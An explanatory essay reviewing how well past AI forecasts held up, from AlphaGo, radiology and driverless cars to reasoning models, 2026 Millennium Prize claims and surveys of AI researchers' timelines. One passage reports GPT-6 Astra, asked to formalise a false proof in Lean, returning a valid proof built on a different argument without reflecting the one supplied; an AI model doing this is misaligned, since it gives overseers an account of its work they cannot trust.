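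It took less than two years. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, saw those games and expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1 in March 2016.

Coulom's estimate was a reasonable extrapolation from the existing method, which he had helped invent. Programs of the time played out thousands of random continuations of a game and favoured the moves that won most often. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept a version of this search and added two neural networks. One learned from about 30 million positions in human games to suggest promising moves, then improved by playing against itself. The other learned to estimate who was winning. On a single machine, AlphaGo was rated almost 1,000 points above Crazy Stone, a gap at which the stronger player should win more than 99% of games.

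Forecasters could have anticipated some of this. In December 2014, two research groups reported neural networks that predicted an expert Go player's next move 44% and 55% of the time. These results were a good reason to shorten a ten-year estimate, though probably not to two years.

Go programs still had weaknesses after AlphaGo's win. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program that was normally far stronger than any human. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones in a pattern that it failed to recognise as dangerous. A program can be superhuman on average and still lose badly in unusual positions. Forecasters made larger errors when they ignored the same problem in medicine and driving.

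### Radiologists and driverless cars

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but said it might take ten. He reasoned that a network could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees in a career.

Networks soon did well on tests. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But American hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and in 2025 American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places. Radiologists were still reading scans when the ten years ended in November 2026.

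Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Deena Mousa, in a 2025 article for the magazine *Works in Progress*, cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and patients, choosing and supervising scans, and teaching. If software halved the time spent interpreting images, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day, and a 22% rise in the number of scans would use that up. Cheaper and faster scanning tends to produce such a rise.

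Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defense is partly fair. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk so that one radiologist, rather than two, could read most of them. The reading workload fell by 44% and the clinics found 29% more cancers. But Hinton's advice was about how many radiologists to train, which depends on all the work radiologists do, including work other than image analysis.

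Early forecasts for driverless cars went wrong in a similar way.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: large numbers of fully driverless cars in ride services in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
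| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such trip by then |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, so someone who concluded in 2021 that driverless taxis would never work was wrong too. But Waymo had added cities one at a time, after mapping and testing each, and its service was very different from a car that any owner can send anywhere.

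Demonstrations misled people because driving requires extreme reliability. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked out in 2016 how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a chance p of a death in each mile. The chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this chance must fall to 5%, which gives:

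n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A flawless drive across the United States covers about 3,000 miles, so a forecaster could have learned almost nothing from one about whether the car was safe enough to sell. Gathering enough evidence would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

### Things language models would never learn

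A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) did this well enough to write fluent paragraphs, but people disagreed about how much the models understood. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published questions that he thought would show what they failed to understand. In one from January 2020, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 gave the number of frogs as seventeen.

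Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried 157 questions on GPT-3 that summer and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. In one question, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis argued that such systems learn how words go together but have no model of the world the words describe, so more data and larger networks would not solve the problem.

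In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave many of the old questions to a newer version of GPT-3, which got most of them right. Marcus replied that he could easily find new failures, which was true, and that OpenAI might have trained the model on his published examples, which was possible. But later models also handled unpublished questions about frogs and juice, so memorised answers can't explain most of the improvement.

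Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a stronger claim in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

Models soon answered this sort of question. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4, which could not process images, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer placed the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop on top. LeCun wrongly assumed that a model could learn a fact only if a text stated it. People seldom write that objects move with tables, but a model can apparently learn this by combining what it learns from the many texts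 about trays, carts and spilled drinks.

In 2024, LeCun made a better argument about the amount of information in text. A large model of the time trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, or fifty times as much. This may help explain why robots still lag behind chatbots, and LeCun continues to hold that human-level AI must learn from the physical world. But his argument never supported the claim about the table, because a fact that simple takes very few bytes to convey.

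Both critics can also say that AI companies changed the systems, training later models in new ways and enabling them to search the web, run programs and process images. Marcus argued in 2025 that the models' use of computer code as a tool vindicated his long-standing view that neural networks need help from symbolic programs. He has a point, since nobody has scaled up GPT-3 without changing anything else. But people planning for AI need to know what the systems will be able to do, so a forecast that holds only if developers add no new methods is not much help to them.

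Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better. OpenAI's model o3 was much better at mathematics than its older model o1, but OpenAI reported in April 2025 that o3 gave false information in answer to 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for o1.

### The scaling wall of late 2024

Many AI researchers had by then come to expect steady progress from scale. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error (its "loss") falls smoothly as developers use more computation C for training, roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05). Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so each 11% cut in the loss takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Progress continues on this account, but a small cut in the loss may or may not bring abilities that users notice.

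In November 2024 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Marcus wrote that this confirmed what he had said for years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

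AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents predicted, among other things, the best score any system would achieve by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The record was 2% when the survey opened. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, which was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, got only about 10% when it tested the version of o3 released in April 2025, but this was still about five times the old record.

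The jump came from reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. To build one, developers start with an ordinary language model and give it problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes long attempts at each problem, the computer checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model also writes much more before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question.

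The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear test of this method in January 2025. One of its existing models solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students. After training with this method, and with no increase in size, the model solved 71%. Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, solved 37% of the same problems, compared with 9% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o and 87% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

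Pre-training still helped, but the new method helped far more. Sutskever was at least partly right that pre-training was yielding less, and Altman was right that progress would continue. The people who did worst concluded from the weaker gains in pre-training that progress would not continue. They had little excuse by November, since o1-preview had been public for two months.

Whether reasoning models count as a paradigm shift depends on how strictly one uses the term. They are still large neural networks that start by learning to predict text, so no rival research community replaced the old one. But developers changed what they used computation for, and a forecast based only on the size of pre-training runs would have missed the change.

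Epoch AI later measured the effect on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before. This is good evidence that progress on benchmarks sped up, but weaker evidence of the cause. April 2024 is five months before o1-preview came out, so either other improvements contributed or the estimated date is slightly too early. Many of the benchmarks also consist of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers train reasoning models on such problems, so the index may exaggerate the speedup in other kinds of work.

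Todd (2026) expected fast progress but still underestimated it, as he describes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the faster and slower rates. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts were too slow. Choosing a rate in the middle was sensible with less than a year of data, but he should have given a wide range around it.

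Todd also admits to misreading benchmark scores. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal in size to one from 10% to 20%. Using odds is slightly more exact. If a system solves 2% of a test (odds of 1 to 49) and the odds double every few months, its next scores will be roughly 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. A forecaster who expects the first two-point gain to repeat each period would predict 14% after six periods instead of 57%. Progress can therefore look stalled at very low scores shortly before the scores rise quickly.

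### Olympiad gold

In late 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected AI to advance in sudden jumps, while Christiano expected smoother progress. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system would be good enough for a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

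In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. If we take Yudkowsky's figure as 16%, the Brier scores are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. The outcome favours Yudkowsky by two to one, which is weak evidence about AI and almost no evidence about whether progress comes in jumps.

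Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests up to 2025, and this didn't happen. In 2025 neither company's system solved problem 6, the hardest. DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, when only five contestants did, but Christiano had written a rule in advance for choosing the hardest problem. Under that rule, the hardest problem in 2024 was problem 3, which the systems failed to solve, so the outcome of the forecast depended on how the question defined "hardest".

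### The 2054 estimate and Navier–Stokes

AI researchers expected research mathematics to take much longer. Todd reports that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 of them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Their median date for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such a result. He did so in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

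On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI claimed to have proved that it doesn't, because the speed can become infinite in a finite time (a "blow-up"). According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in a blog post with the same title, its AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after it launched them, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

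The proof uses an outside force to stir the fluid. The official problem statement allows this, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but many mathematicians also want to know what happens without an outside force. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

Mathematicians generally believe the result but have not finished checking it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the mathematicians it interviewed thought the 166-page paper was technically correct but very hard to read. The Lean proof is the main reason for confidence, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that it is not the same as the written proof.

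One of their examples is an estimate that bounds the derivatives of a solution by the derivatives of a given function F. The paper's claimed bound requires only m + 4 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of the solution, but the closest Lean theorems require m + 5. The Lean estimate is weaker and rests on a different calculation, so it can't confirm the one in the paper. In another example, a bound on the fluid's pressure, the Lean version differs from the paper's in both result and argument.

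Bastounis and colleagues also give a school-level example of how this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof that factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the system returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this did not show whether the argument they had supplied was correct.

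In May 2022 Marcus listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, including converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now produce Lean proofs of hard theorems, but if "convert" means keeping the original argument, he may still be right. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can translate such proofs faithfully in every case, because mathematical prose is ambiguous. Their result concerns the worst case, however, and human translators face the same ambiguity.

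They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, refers only to "claims" that it has been. The institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The claim is therefore probably correct but not yet settled.

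Three other claims followed that autumn. Mint describes the checks on two of them in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

| Claim in 2026 | What the claimants released | Outside checks by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with an outside force (OpenAI, 8 September) | Paper and Lean proof | Mathematicians think it is correct; Bastounis and colleagues found that paper and Lean proof differ |
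| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, exists mathematically; half of a prize problem (OpenAI, 26 October) | Lean proof, but not the 1,147-page written one | Five physicists convened by OpenAI accept it |
| Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers (Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with the AI model Claude, 20 November) | 17 million lines of Lean, no conventional paper | Two Lean organisations certified both the statement and the proof |
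| Navier–Stokes blow-up without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November) | 79-page paper, without a data file needed for a key step | Nobody can check it fully yet |

The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence against the 2054 estimate. Lean checks a proof only against the statement someone typed in, so the two organisations first confirmed that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026). The Clay Institute calls the proof formally verified but is still waiting for people to understand it.

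Todd also writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, which is harder to confirm. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public collection have Lean proofs.

If even one of the prize claims holds, the median in the survey was about 28 years too late. We can't calculate a Brier score for the researchers from this, because a median of 2054 is compatible with some probability on 2026. They may also have been thinking of a machine working alone, whereas Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and Claude supplied key steps. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

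The researchers, who were experts in AI, were also forecasting outside their own field, because the date depended on mathematics too. Mathematicians could tell that Navier–Stokes was close to being solved. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, told NPR that everyone agreed it would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. This only partly excuses the estimate, because the question allowed any problem of that kind, so the researchers only had to estimate when the easiest one would be solved.

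The unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that a proof is "pretty far off". OpenAI's system could build on decades-old work by the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban for the first half, but Witten believes that nothing similar exists for the second. That is a better reason to expect a long wait than the failure of present systems. However, he gave no date, so nobody can score his guess.

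## How reliable are predicted dates for human-level AI?

Anyone could check Hinton's forecast about radiologists once its deadline passed, but most predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future. Researchers have therefore studied the predictions themselves, asking how far away people put the date, whether experts differ from amateurs, and whether the wording of the question changes people's answers.

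### Ninety-five predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that predicted when AI would be about as capable as a human.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and if someone gave a range, he used the midpoint. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or a much stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. These rules can distort what people meant. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

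The predicted dates varied widely, and experts commonly differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). A cynical explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes the predictor's work seem important but comes too late to embarrass them during their career. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way as the rest.

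Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular claim, known as the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

They concluded that experts showed no sign of being better than anyone else at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They had expected this, because psychologists find that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody has had feedback on when human-level AI arrives.

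### What survived the re-examination

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be invalid. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "experts" came from a column that apparently recorded how people had reached their predictions, and marked those based on expert authority rather than, say, a model. Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counted as an expert, but Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, did not.

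In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that publishing the data had allowed someone to find the mistake. He still thinks experts are bad at predicting AI timelines, because they disagree widely, many of their predicted dates have passed, and the task is unsuited to expertise. This is reasonable, but wide disagreement shows only that most of the experts must be wrong, not that they are no better than amateurs.

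AI Impacts also cleaned the dataset. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys, predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart, and some that weren't about general AI. After it added a few others, the dataset had 65 predictions. It then separated people who worked on AGI from other AI researchers, and Armstrong calculated how often each group predicted a date 10 to 25 years ahead.

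| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median date in those predictions | Share 10–25 years ahead, including older predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 | 47% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% |

These groups are very small, but the 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers is what we would expect if prior commitments affected forecasts. People who already believe that AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it. Some of the gap could also arise because the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, which AI Impacts didn't check.

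The predictions still cluster to some extent. Across all groups, 36% were 10 to 25 years ahead, but AGI researchers and futurists chose dates in that range far more often than other AI researchers.

Even a strong cluster wouldn't prove that people reason badly. Suppose someone believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it won't arrive within 20 years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so this person's median is 20 years ahead. If ten years pass without human-level AI, the same reasoning still puts the median 20 years ahead, so the person has been consistent. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable forecasts look the same after time has passed.

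The same page describes a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions therefore tend to be shorter than predictions overall. Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions looked like the full set, so people's predictions have probably changed over time. This weakens the case that recent predictions share the faults of old ones.

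Comparing old and new predictions directly is a better test. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, with differences small enough to be chance. The six predictions from before 1980 were all shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years, which had a one in 64 probability of happening by chance. But an early survey of 63 people by Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, had a median of 50 years. That figure is rough because the survey offered no choices between 20 and 50 years. Still, the early optimists who made public predictions were probably not typical of their colleagues.

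The finding that people don't predict AI dates to fall within their own lifetimes held up best. If they did, older people would predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait in the cleaned dataset was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The dataset also overrepresents people with exciting views, because they are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts compared its predictors with similar people who had answered surveys. About half the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the public statements, and the rest gave about the same dates. This is a good reason to ask researchers directly.

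### The large surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results.

| Year fielded | Sample size | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
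| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the 2022 survey's predicted date as 2059 instead of 2060. It also says that for the 2024 sample, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 responses, then removed people they had invited by mistake.

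Nine in ten people invited to the 2023 survey didn't respond, and those who care more about AI's future may have been more likely to answer. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the survey, one reader suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and paying them around $100 each, twice what participants had received. Paul Christiano asked the reader how large the bias might be.

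Suppose, for example, that respondents to the 2024 survey give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, and that the 90% of researchers who didn't respond would have said 40% on average. The figure for everyone would be 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%. That would push the median back by some years, but researchers would still think HLMI quite likely by mid-century. A much larger difference between the groups would move the median further. In 2023 the organisers found that most groups of researchers they could compare responded at similar rates, but they couldn't check whether non-respondents held different opinions.

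The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies. According to Portfolio, the organisers think so too, because these companies now publish less in the venues where the survey recruits. This may make the survey's predicted dates later. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies. The company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they have also staked their careers, and often money, on rapid progress.

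### How the wording changes the date

The surveys ask about HLMI in two ways. Some participants get fixed probabilities and supply the years, as in "How many years until a 50% chance of HLMI?" Others get fixed years and supply the probabilities, as in "How likely is HLMI within 20 years?" AI Impacts then combines the answers in three steps:

1. Each participant answers for three probabilities or three years, which gives three points on a graph of probability against time.
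2. The researchers fit a smooth curve to those points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions.
3. They average everyone's curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The headline date is therefore not the typical participant's own median. Suppose half the participants give HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and half give it 10%. The average reaches 50% in 2047, although no participant gives a probability near 50% for that year.

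Participants asked for the probability of HLMI by fixed years tend to imply later dates than those asked for the year when it reaches a given probability. The two questions should produce the same curve, since someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance by 2050 should answer 50% to the first and 2050 to the second. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

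The organisers assign the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, and the difference comes from the wording. Many participants probably don't have settled probabilities in mind and work them out when asked. A question about 20 years prompts them to think about what could go wrong by then, while a question about when HLMI becomes 50% likely prompts them to imagine that it eventually will.

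Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a much larger difference, although occupations consist of tasks. Even fitting those tasks together is a task, so machines that can do every task, as HLMI requires, can do every occupation. For any year t:

P(all occupations automatable by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

Full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, and could come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of any job. Yet in all four surveys, the answers as a whole put it decades later than HLMI.

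These predictions are hard to defend by saying that customers will want human workers, because the survey tells participants to ignore slow adoption and jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. But participants may not have followed these instructions when they thought about real jobs.

The order of the questions may also contribute. Before participants estimate when all occupations will be automatable, they consider particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one they expect to be among the last. By then they have thought of some specific obstacles. "Every task" is more abstract, and it is easy to agree that a powerful enough machine could do it. Portfolio reports that the organisers don't know why the gap is so large.

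We can't tell by logic alone whether the HLMI date is too early or the automation date is too late. News reports usually lead with the HLMI date, but a government that planned around 2042 because of this survey should know that similar researchers gave 2098 for automation, which is no harder.

### Why nobody can score these dates yet

A median of 2042 leaves a 50% chance on either side, so it wouldn't be wrong if HLMI arrived in 2035 or 2060. Earlier parts of the forecast can be checked sooner, but we won't learn much from them unless HLMI arrives. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, the result favours a sceptic who said 1% by only 1.1 to 1, since the sceptic gave that outcome 99% and the survey gave it 90%. If HLMI does arrive, the result favours the survey by 10 to 1.

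Having thousands of participants doesn't make up for the lack of resolved forecasts, because they are all forecasting the same event. Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

People may also disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll was small, but it shows that even a definition that sounds clear may not settle the question.

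One possible solution is to let a future panel vote on what happened. For some questions in LEAP, its expert survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asks participants to predict how such a panel will vote. The vote gives each question a definite answer, but the forecasts are easy to misread. Someone who predicts that 30% of the panel will say AI progress was rapid may be almost certain that most of the panel will say it was slower, so the 30% shouldn't be read as their probability of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out a mistake of this kind, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

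### What can be checked instead

Long-range forecasts can be checked for consistency before anyone knows the outcome, and the survey answers about tasks are badly inconsistent with those about occupations.

The stability of these forecasts over time is harder to interpret. The predicted date for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and a surprise that big is a good reason to revise a forecast substantially. The 2023 survey also recruited from more conferences and journals, so a change in who answered may explain part of the shift. Either way, anyone who treated 2060 as a firm date in 2022 was relying on an estimate that researchers soon revised.

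The surveys give some evidence against the idea that experts always put human-level AI about 20 years away. The predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. The latest figure is in the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, but if experts habitually said "20 years", the predicted date would move a year later every year, and it has moved earlier instead.

Agreement between different groups is another check on predicted dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when three groups expect AI to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters (generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments) and 2037 for the public. For AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median was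 2047, close to the experts' 2050. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the two groups share much of their information.

Other specialists expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI progress a lot. They roughly mean AI researchers that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. Such a system might not be able to do every physical task, so it should arrive before HLMI. That could explain some of the gap between 2027 and the survey's 2042, though probably not all 15 years.

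In Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, the surveys' organisers say that experts' predictions can be "one important piece of the puzzle" but are not a reliable guide to the truth. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace argues that people have underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

That defence is fair if the aim is to learn what AI researchers believe. A survey of thousands is a better guide to that than public predictions by a few, and repeating the same questions shows how opinion changes. But a large, repeated survey doesn't show that the dates are accurate, and careful sampling can't fix answers that shift by decades with the wording of the question. The best evidence about accuracy will come from the surveys' nearer milestones, such as particular games and writing tasks, because the predicted dates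 for some of those have already passed.

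## How accurate are short-term AI forecasts that have been scored?

When AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers in 2016, it asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing Python code, folding laundry and winning at the video game StarCraft. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argued that good forecasts might be possible because, although nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular.

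Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The researchers had given the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore used their forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He judged that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 because some judgments were close. The researchers' probabilities added up to about nine tasks, and their Brier score was 0.21.

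That is only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that came true, would also have scored 0.21. But nobody knew that share in 2016, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. Levermore calculated that their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

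There is less evidence that the researchers knew which tasks AI would be able to do first. Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. AI could do four of the eight tasks he placed at 50% or above, and six of the 24 he placed at 10%. AI could therefore do a larger share of the tasks rated more likely, but the difference could easily be luck. The rounding also makes the researchers' forecasts look somewhat worse than they were.

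The researchers' dates were too late for some tasks and too early for others. AI could write good Python code by 2023, three years before their 50% date. They had thought it likely that by 2022 AI would fold laundry as well as people and beat the best players at Angry Birds, but no lab had shown a system that did either. Their largest error came to light only later. They gave AI a 50% chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best student had scored 90.

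### Benchmarks and what surrounds them

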